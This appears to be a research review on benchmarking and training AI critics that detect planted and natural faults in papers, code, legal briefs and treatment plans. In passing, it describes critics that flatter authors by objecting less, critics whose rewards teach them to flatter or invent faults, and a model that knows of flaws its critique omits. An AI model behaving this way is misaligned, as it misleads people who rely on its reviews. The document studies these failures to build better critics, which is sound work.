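In the most recent test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 faults of three levels of severity in 30 papers. One of the twelve systems they tested was their own, Skepthical, which checks equations with algebra software, recalculates figures and reads the cited papers.

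| Test | Field | Planted faults | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | GPT-5.5, 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | Number varies by paper | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, 71.6% | 12.3% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 713 | GPT 5, 39.1% | 19.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 | Skepthical, 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, 81.1% | 1.7% |

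Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each team decided how hard its faults would be. Litvak's first set was too easy to separate the models, and making it harder meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 write the faults. They discarded a fault if the model that wrote it considered it too easy or could find it. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 faults, and 468 passed all the filters. The 39.1% score therefore comes from faults chosen partly because a strong model had missed them, so it is a poor measure of how often GPT 5 would notice an ordinary mistake.

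Comparisons within a test are safer, and they show that the request matters about as much as the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics faults, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, they found 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 28.8% to 61.0% with the model and tools unchanged. It ran no calculations after the short request but wrote 21 programs after the long one to check the papers' numbers and equations. A lawyer who types "please review this" probably gets a much weaker review than the model could give.

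The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which were in the flattery tests, are newer and may do better, but a buyer would need to test them to know. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 faults and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Faults of omission

Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 faults. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had removed information. From one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, and the assurance that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would then ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems raised this question.

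Omissions are hard to find because they leave no incorrect text to check. A critic can check an altered number against a table elsewhere in the document, but it can notice a missing disclosure only if it already knows that such papers should have one. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models struggled to identify what someone had deleted from a document even when they also had the original.

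The lawyer's missing objection is an omission of this kind, with one visible clue in the claim on page 9 that counsel "opposed" the emails. Anyone testing critics of briefs should report omissions separately, because a critic could score well on average and still miss all of them. The matching rule also has to allow for omissions. Nguyen and colleagues counted a hit only if the critic quoted the altered passage, which is impossible when the passage has been removed.

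Giving the critic the missing material may not be enough. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code could download the papers that an author cited but never did. Skepthical, which has to read them, found 46.7% of the planted citation faults in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned that literature well. No model will have learned the transcript of an ordinary contract trial, so a critic of briefs probably has to be forced to open it.

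### Reviews that did not react to broken reasoning

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether breaking a paper's logic changes its automatic review. They took 133 published papers on AI and language processing and had a model break the link between evidence and claim. Some versions overstated a finding, for example by changing a claim that a system beat certain rivals to a claim that it beat "all existing models". Others added a result that the experiments had not produced, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion. There were 391 of these versions, and 540 more with only harmless edits to spelling, grammar, phrasing or layout.

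Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an altered paper with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. None of the automatic reviewers they tested reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits. The reviewers ran on older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. To check their method, the researchers also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and the method detected its reaction on all three measures.

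This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers measured the average change in the reviews and did not check whether they mentioned the particular flaw. The reviews also varied a great deal even after harmless edits, when the new review shared only 27% to 57% of its points with the old one, depending on the reviewer. One extra sentence about a flaw could easily be lost in that variation. The artificial reviewer had an easier task because it paraphrased one fixed review each time. Even so, an author who looked only at the score and general tone of these reviews would not have learned that the argument no longer held.

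Results are better in tests that use newer models and look for each fault by name. When Nguyen and colleagues planted faults, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of those in experimental design, 83.3% of the false claims and 70% of the reasoning faults, but only 47.3% of the altered symbols and numbers. The figure for reasoning is the least certain. Every system's score in that category is a multiple of ten, so the category may contain only ten faults.

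The harmless edits are worth including in any test because they show how much reviews differ by chance, as the second baseline review does in a flattery test.

### Separating accuracy from harshness

A critic that objects to everything has a perfect hit rate. To see whether it can tell faulty work from sound work, the tester has to combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, does this with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas in a form that suits language models:

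d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z is based on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

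In the model behind the formulas, each document gives the critic some impression of how likely a fault is. These impressions form one bell curve for sound documents and another, further to the right, for faulty ones. The critic objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and when it is zero the critic cannot tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The critic is reluctant to object when c is positive and objects readily when c is negative.

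Suppose two critics each review 100 faulty briefs and the 100 sound versions of the same briefs. The figures are hypothetical.

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 | 53% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 86% |
| B, when the user claims authorship | 40% | 4% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 91% |

For critic A, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.7) is 0.52, a difference of 0.32. Critic A is the harsher of the two and finds more of the faults, but it is much worse at telling faulty briefs from sound ones. It also objects to most sound briefs, so its objection gives the lawyer little reason to worry.

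The last row shows what flattery could look like in this test. When critic B is told that the user wrote the brief, it objects less often to both faulty and sound briefs. Its d′ stays near 1.5, so it still distinguishes the two about as well, but c doubles, which means its threshold for objecting is higher. A developer who tracked only the share of objections that were correct would see a rise from 86% to 91% and might mistake the flattery for an improvement.

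Problems with d′ and c also need different fixes. A critic with a low d′ needs a better model, better instructions or more information, such as the trial transcript. If d′ is good but c is too high, the critic can already recognize faults, and the developer has to make it more willing to report them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in real data, though in the opposite direction. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one of them. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully someone had verified it, the models rejected 60% of the sound recommendations, up from 39% without the account. They rejected nearly all the bad ones in both cases. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models had become more inclined to reject recommendations (c went from −0.94 to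 −1.59). They were no worse at telling sound recommendations from bad ones (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66).

Whether that much suspicion is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues calculated that, per 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account prevented 7 misses and caused 105 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. This may well be true on an appeal, because the lawyer can dismiss a mistaken warning about the objection by opening the transcript, but missing a real problem with it can lose the case.

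Some care is needed to get usable numbers from a real test:

- **Sample size.** With 100 matched pairs, the standard error of d′ in this example is between 0.2 and 0.3, and that of c is half as large. A tester could detect critic B's change in c but not a small loss of sensitivity.
- **Perfect scores.** If the critic finds every fault, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to the number of documents behind each rate.
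- **Free-form comments.** On a sound brief, a critic could invent any of a hundred faults and will rarely choose the one that the tester had in mind, so F will be close to zero however much it invents. The tester can instead ask the same direct question about both versions, such as whether the brief shows that counsel objected.
- **Unequal curves.** The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where the faulty documents vary more, as they would if some planted faults were glaring and others subtle. A tester can also ask the critic how confident it is and calculate how often a faulty version gets a higher rating than a sound one, which needs no assumption about the curves.

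### Pooling several critics

Different models miss different faults, so combining their comments finds more. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 faults, 20 more than the best of them alone, and the two commercial services added another two. Litvak also ran the same models three times each, but the repeat runs found nothing new. Six models running under OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the faults that Nguyen and colleagues planted, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone.

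The pool also includes every critic's false alarms, which neither study measured. If six critics each independently raise a false alarm on 10% of sound briefs, 47% of sound briefs will draw at least one objection. Even if pooling also raises the hit rate from 60% to 80%, d′ falls from 1.53 to 0.92, and the lawyer is worse informed than with a single critic. Real critics share some mistakes, so the damage would be smaller. A pool is most useful when something checks each complaint against the document before the lawyer reads it.

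### Comments that match no planted fault

Most of a critic's comments don't concern the planted faults, and many of them may be right, since even good documents have flaws. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments per paper on papers with awards, high review scores or many citations, and about 22 per paper on rejected or poorly rated ones. Nguyen and colleagues could not say how many of the 16 were justified.

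Zubeldia and colleagues used language models and mechanical checks to test whether comments on unaltered papers were correct. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments.

They call this share of false comments the false-positive rate. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound documents that drew a false alarm. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 comments on the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, and 12 were false. With detailed instructions it made 69, and 9 were false. The author had fewer false comments to deal with, but the false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. Neither percentage can go into the formula for d′, which uses the false-alarm rate.

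In these tests, language models also did the matching, and they seem to be good at it. Xi and colleagues' automatic matching, which combined a model judge with a measure of text overlap, agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases, not counting 32 on which the annotators disagreed with each other. Zubeldia and colleagues found that three judge models agreed closely when they had a list of the planted faults, with correlations of at least 0.90. When the same kind of panel had to decide whether other general comments were true, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. A tester can leave the matching to a model and spot-check it, but should pay experts to judge the remaining comments.

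Authors' reactions are a poor substitute for those experts. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, where users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments and disliked 283. A model judge classified 38.5% of the disliked comments as false, 17.3% as trivial, 15.2% as demanding unreasonable detail, and 22.3% as correct but dismissed by the author. A developer who treated every dislike as an error would also train the critic to stop making those correct comments.

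### Planted and natural faults

Some faults planted to test a critic are not real faults. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted faults by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. If that sample is typical, a perfect critic would score between about 83% and 95% on their test, so the best system's 71.6% is closer to the highest achievable score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

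The valid faults in these tests may still differ from the mistakes people make. Litvak drew faults evenly from each category, but nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Language models wrote the faults in most of these tests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may tend to produce mistakes that other models easily detect.

Planting a fault can also leave traces elsewhere in the document. One of the faults planted in the astrophysics papers changed 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract, while the rest of the paper still said 14. A critic can catch that by comparing two passages, without knowing any astrophysics. Real misunderstandings are usually consistent throughout a document. A lawyer who mistakenly believed that the objection had been made would write the whole brief on that assumption, so no passage would contradict another. If a tester deleted the objection from a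 sound brief, a leftover phrase such as "as counsel argued when objecting" would reveal the deletion.

Counting faults equally also distorts scores. The subtle faults that Zubeldia and colleagues planted included writing "affect" for "effect", so a critic could get as much credit for a cosmetic correction as for catching a reversed conclusion. Equal counting also favours long lists. Reviewer3 is designed to give only a few high-priority comments, which partly explains its low scores. Testers of professional critics should weight each fault by the harm it would do, so that the missing objection counts for more than a long list of misspellings.

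Published tests also become less useful over time, because developers can train on them. Litvak released all the papers and faults and advises others to repeat the exercise on new documents. Planted faults are likewise a less reliable test of a critic that was trained on planted faults, since it may have learned what they look like.

The best safeguard is to include some natural faults that someone has independently confirmed. Retracted papers are one source, although Xi and colleagues point out that retraction notices often don't specify what was wrong. Appeal courts are more explicit. When a court refuses to consider an argument because nobody raised it at trial, it identifies the fault in its opinion, and the brief containing the fault is often a public record. If a critic finds most of the planted omissions but few of the natural faults, the planted ones were too easy.

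## Training a critic on work with faults inserted on purpose

Planted faults can train a critic as well as test one. Raters in ordinary RLHF often miss faults, but raters who inserted a fault themselves can easily tell which critiques found it. If every rater in the earlier hypothetical example knew about the missing objection, the honest critique of the lawyer's brief would win 90% of its comparisons, and its reward would be 2.2 higher than the flattering answer's.

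OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT on computer code with faults inserted on purpose. In an earlier OpenAI project, models learned to criticise by copying people.

### Learning from human critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on critiques that paid labellers wrote about short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For example, when one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, a labeller pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

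The researchers then asked labellers to list every flaw in a summary. Labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, most of them minor. To check that people were not just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers included summaries that a labeller had written to contain a well-hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers.

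The same model also learned to predict whether a labeller would find any flaw in a summary. Saunders and colleagues used this to test whether the model could detect flaws that it did not state. They had it write two summaries and chose between them either by its predictions or by how severe people judged the flaws in its critiques to be. Choosing by prediction gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models, so the model had information about quality that its critiques left out. Some of that information may not have concerned flaws, since a model could recognise a careless labeller's writing style. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, choosing by critique worked better.

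A model could similarly predict that the lawyer's brief will lose but not mention the objection. Training the model to copy human critiques does little to fix this, because the model never learns which of two critiques is better.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, added that comparison. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and reviews code that ChatGPT wrote. Its training had six steps:

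1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's programs to insert a subtle bug. In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but after the edit every entry refers to the same list, so changing one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it during a code review.
3. An existing critic reviews the altered program three times. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one.
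4. The contractor compares four critiques without seeing their sources. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description. The contractor rates whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
5. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

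The third step removes obvious bugs without requiring bugs that no critic could find. A bug that the critic has an 80% chance of finding in each review passes about half the time. At 95%, it passes only 14% of the time. The reward model learns little about finding bugs from the ranking unless some critiques catch the bug and others miss it. The researchers did not strictly enforce this step but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

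Hiding the sources probably worked less well, because contractors could recognise their own descriptions. They typically rated these more highly than independent raters did.

### Why inserted bugs gave better training data

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI expected that if contractors ranked critiques of unmodified code, style would influence the rankings, and contractors would have trouble checking obscure claims or noticing what a critique had missed. Many unmodified programs also have no serious bug, so they give a critic little practice in finding one.

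Their data support this reasoning. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. This comparison is the most direct evidence for inserting faults, although it was scored by GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers suspect that disagreement among contractors led to a worse reward model, but did not test this separately.

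### What CriticGPT achieved

On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in the same percentage. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely do better. The researchers also estimated that the gain from training was about the same as the gain from using 30 times more pretraining compute, the computing power used when a model first learns to predict text.

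An earlier rater had already noticed these naturally occurring bugs, so the test left out any that people had overlooked. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Part of the difference may come from training, because CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A legal critic might stop mentioning missing objections if nobody creates that fault in its training briefs.

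In another experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. The edited critiques had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, though more than critiques people wrote unaided. They were also more complete than the unaided critiques, and contractors preferred them to those 60% of the time. This was no better than CriticGPT's own result, so the person's main contribution was removing false complaints. People did not catch all of them, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) warns that invented bugs sometimes led trainers to make labelling mistakes.

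CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. On difficult programming-competition problems, an early version of the critic did not significantly help people choose the correct program from a pair.

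The researchers also trained separate models to predict only whether someone had altered a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore find faults that a yes-or-no prediction misses, though Saunders and colleagues found the reverse with summaries.

### Choosing how many faults to report

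McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented and trivial ones. To control this balance, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest score:

score = reward + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Every comment refers to a highlighted passage, so the last term roughly counts the complaints. The search forces the critic to highlight a passage and generates four continuations. It keeps the two with the highest rewards, forces another highlight in each, and generates four continuations of each. After two more rounds, it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.

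Suppose a brief has three serious faults and the search produces the critiques below. The figures are hypothetical.

| Critique | Highlighted passages | Real faults missed | Invented faults | Reward | Score, modifier 0 | Score, modifier 0.3 | Score, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.5** | 3.4 |
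| Long | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | **4.0** |

The short critique is chosen if the modifier is below 0.2, and the long one if it is above 0.4. When the modifier is raised from 0.3 to 0.6, the chosen critique includes the last real fault but also two more invented ones. This works much like lowering the threshold for objecting. McAleese and colleagues tested settings that produced two to five highlighted passages on average, and normally used one that produced four. They did not know which balance between real and invented faults was best.

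The search always forces at least one highlight, so it cannot return a critique with no complaints, which is a serious defect when a brief may be sound. A developer could add "no serious fault" as a candidate with no highlighted passages and score it by its reward alone. Alternatively, the critic could first predict whether the brief has a serious fault, as Saunders and colleagues' model did for summaries, and write a critique only if it predicts one.

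### Replacing the people who insert faults

Later researchers have often had models insert the faults. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model to turn correct steps in mathematical solutions into incorrect ones, and another copy, the critic, to detect them. To check that an altered step mattered, they had a third model complete the solution several times from each version. They accepted the fault only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. The critic gained a point for detecting the fault and lost one for missing it, and the copy that inserted it got the opposite score.

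After two rounds, the critic's average score on one test with human-labelled steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. On another test, DeltaBench, the share of errors it found fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. By the formulas in the previous section, d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.54 and c from −0.23 to 0.20. The critic had become better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones but less willing to object, so the hit rate alone would have made the training look like a failure.

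The faults also had to stay hard for the critic to catch. When the inserting model fooled the critic only 13% of the time, another round of training on the results lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got the improvement to 77.7% by using an earlier critic that the inserting model could fool about a third of the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar contest. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a single model both corrupts the reasoning and learns to repair it.

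Models can also replace the people who rank critiques. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had four models criticise each answer and used GPT-4 to judge every comment. They kept a pair of critiques for training only if the preferred one led to better revisions. *Critique-RL* (2025) also assesses critiques by the revisions they lead to.

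### Whether the training carries over to natural faults

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their inserted bugs differed considerably from natural ones. Later results suggest that this difference can matter a great deal. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to detect answers that misread or omitted figures from a table. Training on mistakes that a model had actually made raised the critic's F1, which combines precision with the hit rate, from 69.5% to 78.2%, and also improved its performance on tables unlike those in its training data. Training on mistakes inserted by fixed rules helped on material similar to the training data but made the critic worse on financial tables and on answers from a different type of model.

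However, *OS-Oracle* (2025) reports that for critics that check a model's actions on a computer screen, training on inserted mistakes worked better than training on mistakes that GPT-4o had identified. GPT-4o may have labelled many actions wrongly. If so, natural faults are the better training data only if they are identified reliably.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on reasoning with inserted errors, followed by corrections, did not learn to correct their own mistakes. This is weaker evidence about critics, because they review someone else's work.

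Simple edits may also be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewing hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs made by a single mechanical change. They also rejected about 22% of correct designs, so missed bugs were the smaller problem. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger difference in software review, with an F1 of 0.847 on inserted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. CriticGPT's inserted bugs, however, were harder for people to find than the natural ones, probably because contractors had designed them to escape a critic and someone had already caught all the natural ones.

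### OpenAI's later code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's current approach to code review. The researchers write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was unsuitable for practical use. They still trained a model specifically to review, but they also gave it access to the whole code base and let it run programs. Even before the special training, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Access to the trial record would probably help a critic of briefs in the same way. The paper does not mention inserted bugs, and one of the tests used problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code.

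They also chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments with a high expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct warning about the missing objection is worth 40 hours of the lawyer's time, checking it takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The critic should then give the warning if it has at least a 2.5% chance of being right. A better heading that is worth six minutes but takes twelve to consider isn't worth suggesting, even if the critic is certain it is better. A legal critic should therefore report possible fatal faults on much weaker evidence than small ones.

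Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same system as a checker during training, where catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms.

### Building the data for a brief or a treatment plan

Nobody appears to have published a critic of legal briefs or treatment plans trained in the way CriticGPT was. The method below is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above with existing tests:

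- *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) inserts ten kinds of flaw into more than 7,500 contracts.
- *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds invented citations to excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in court.
- *MEDEC* (2024) provides clinical notes that are either correct or contain one error in diagnosis, treatment, management or cause. It includes a training set, so it is the closest precedent for a treatment plan.

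An experienced appeal lawyer or clinician should choose each fault. A model can draft it, but the specialist should check the draft. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models often inserted bugs that were too obvious, and that some of GPT-4's came with a comment pointing out the bug. An existing critic would then review the altered document three times, as in CriticGPT's training.

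A fault should count only if it could change the result of the appeal or the patient's care. A second specialist would confirm this by comparing the two versions. In a treatment plan, the fault might be a dose not adjusted for poor kidney function, a drug the patient is allergic to, or a missing follow-up test. Omissions should make up a fixed share of the examples, since CriticGPT learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare in its training. For each fault, the specialist would record the location, problem, remedy and severity, much as Lan and colleagues' models did for each comment.

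About half of the documents should be sound, ideally the unaltered versions of the faulty ones, so that the critic can't score well by always reporting a serious fault. Suppose it gains a point for correctly judging whether a document has a serious fault and loses one for getting it wrong. If three quarters of the documents are faulty, a critic that always reports a fault averages half a point. If half are faulty, it averages zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. If only a fifth of real drafts have a serious fault, a critic trained on an even split will report faults too often unless the developer raises its threshold for reporting them before release. Some sound versions should also contain a spelling mistake or awkward sentence, so that the critic learns not to treat cosmetic problems as serious.

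*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts every comment that matches no planted error as false, even if it identifies a real fault that was already in the document. Training with that rule would teach a critic to keep quiet about real problems. Specialists should therefore look for serious faults in the original documents and check unexpected comments before penalising them. For sound documents, the critic should learn to answer "no serious fault" instead of "no faults", so that it can still mention small ones.

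The specialist who inserted the fault would then rank several critiques, one of which is always just "no serious fault". That critique should rank at or near the top for a sound brief and at the bottom for a faulty one. A second specialist who has the description of the fault should also rank the critiques, because CriticGPT's contractors overrated their own.

The work would be expensive. Judging by the length statistics that McAleese and colleagues give, their training data included about 7,300 programs with human-written critiques. Doing the same for that many briefs, at two hours each, would take 14,600 hours, or about eight lawyers working full time for a year. Most developers would therefore need models to draft the faults and help with the ranking. They should also spend some of the specialists' time collecting natural faults, and keep some of these out of the training data for testing.

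## Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

CriticGPT's training depended on people who knew where the faults were, and such people are expensive to hire for legal briefs. Another approach doesn't require anyone to judge the critique. A second model, the reviser, rewrites the draft in response to the critique, and the critic gets a reward if the revision is better. The developer then only needs a way to score drafts, and in some fields a computer can do the scoring.

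### The training loop

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. A model writes a draft in response to a task.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the draft, typically between 4 and 16.
3. The reviser, which stays fixed while the critic trains, rewrites the draft one or more times in response to each critique.
4. A test, an answer key or a model judge gives each revision a score, S.
5. The reward for critique i is the average score of its M revisions: R<sub>i</sub> = (S<sub>i1</sub> + … + S<sub>iM</sub>) / M.
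6. The training algorithm compares critiques of the same draft by calculating A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R). Critiques with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A less likely.

If three critiques of a draft receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second about the same. If all three receive 0.9, the critic learns nothing from that draft, however good or bad the critiques were.

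### Scoring revisions with tests and answer keys

Code is the easiest case because a developer can run it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL on 18,820 programming problems. The reward was 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the model that wrote the programs solved 7.9% at the first attempt. One revision raised this to 8.4% with critiques from the same model before training, 10.7% with critiques from GPT-4o and 11.8% with CTRL's. Five rounds with CTRL raised it to 16.2%. One revision broke a working program in 0.9% of cases with CTRL's critiques and 1.8% with the untrained critic's.

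The advantage did not hold everywhere. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs and solved 35.4% with the untrained critic's help and 33.4% with CTRL's. CTRL also prompted larger rewrites. Revised programs averaged 0.31 in similarity to the originals, compared with 0.48 when the model criticised itself. The tests did not reward leaving sound code alone, but a lawyer with a filing deadline would care whether the sound parts of a draft were left alone.

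*Critique-RL* describes the problems with using the revision as the only source of reward. On math problems with known answers, a critic that earned a point for each correct revision became too timid and encouraged the reviser to keep its answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This critic became too aggressive, and revisions made more correct answers wrong.

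A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an objection leads the reviser to fix 30% of wrong drafts but spoil 30% of right ones, and the reviser leaves the draft alone if the critic approves it. Under the first reward, objecting has a higher expected reward than approving only if the draft has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. Under the second, the threshold is 17%. The model in this experiment gets about a third of such problems wrong, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best by approving everything under the first reward and objecting to everything under the second. It could learn to flatter or to invent faults even if no human rated its critiques.

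In signal detection terms, these rewards mainly moved the critic's threshold for objecting. *Critique-RL* tries to improve its sensitivity first. In the first stage, the critic earns a point for correctly judging whether the draft is right. In the second, the reward is

R = (1 if the revision is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the critic's verdict on the draft was correct)

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage produced. *ReCrit* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding corrections and penalising the loss of a right answer.

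With a 7-billion-parameter model as both critic and reviser, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 45.7% to 58.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, it rose from 75.7% to 87.7%, but on the multiple-choice problems of AQuA only from 63.4% to 65.8%. The researchers removed parts of the method from a smaller version, whose first attempts scored 36.9% on MATH and 50.0% on AQuA:

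| Version | MATH, after revision | MATH, correct verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Second stage without the verdict reward and drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |

Removing the first stage lowered scores by 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. The AQuA scores move in steps of about 0.4 points, which implies a test of about 250 questions, so the drop amounts to about seven of them. Removing the verdict reward from the second stage hurt the verdicts most, lowering their scores by 5.1 points on MATH and 8.3 on AQuA. Accurate verdicts matter more for a lawyer than for the reviser, because the lawyer needs to know whether the brief has a serious fault before deciding whether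 to change it.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two signals differently. The critic earns one point for a correct verdict. If the draft was wrong and the critic flagged it, the critic also earns the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. Objecting to a sound draft therefore earns no reward. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 21.2% for one model and from 49.1% to 56.3% for a stronger one.

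Most of the first model's improvement came from the verdict reward. When Tang and colleagues trained the critic on verdicts throughout, accuracy reached 19.6%, so the revision reward added only 1.6 of the 6.8 points. On a set of Olympiad problems, it added 2.1 of the 9.9 points. The test favours good verdicts because the reviser tries again only when the critic marks the draft as wrong. A critic could therefore raise the score by flagging incorrect drafts, even if it wrote nothing useful about them.

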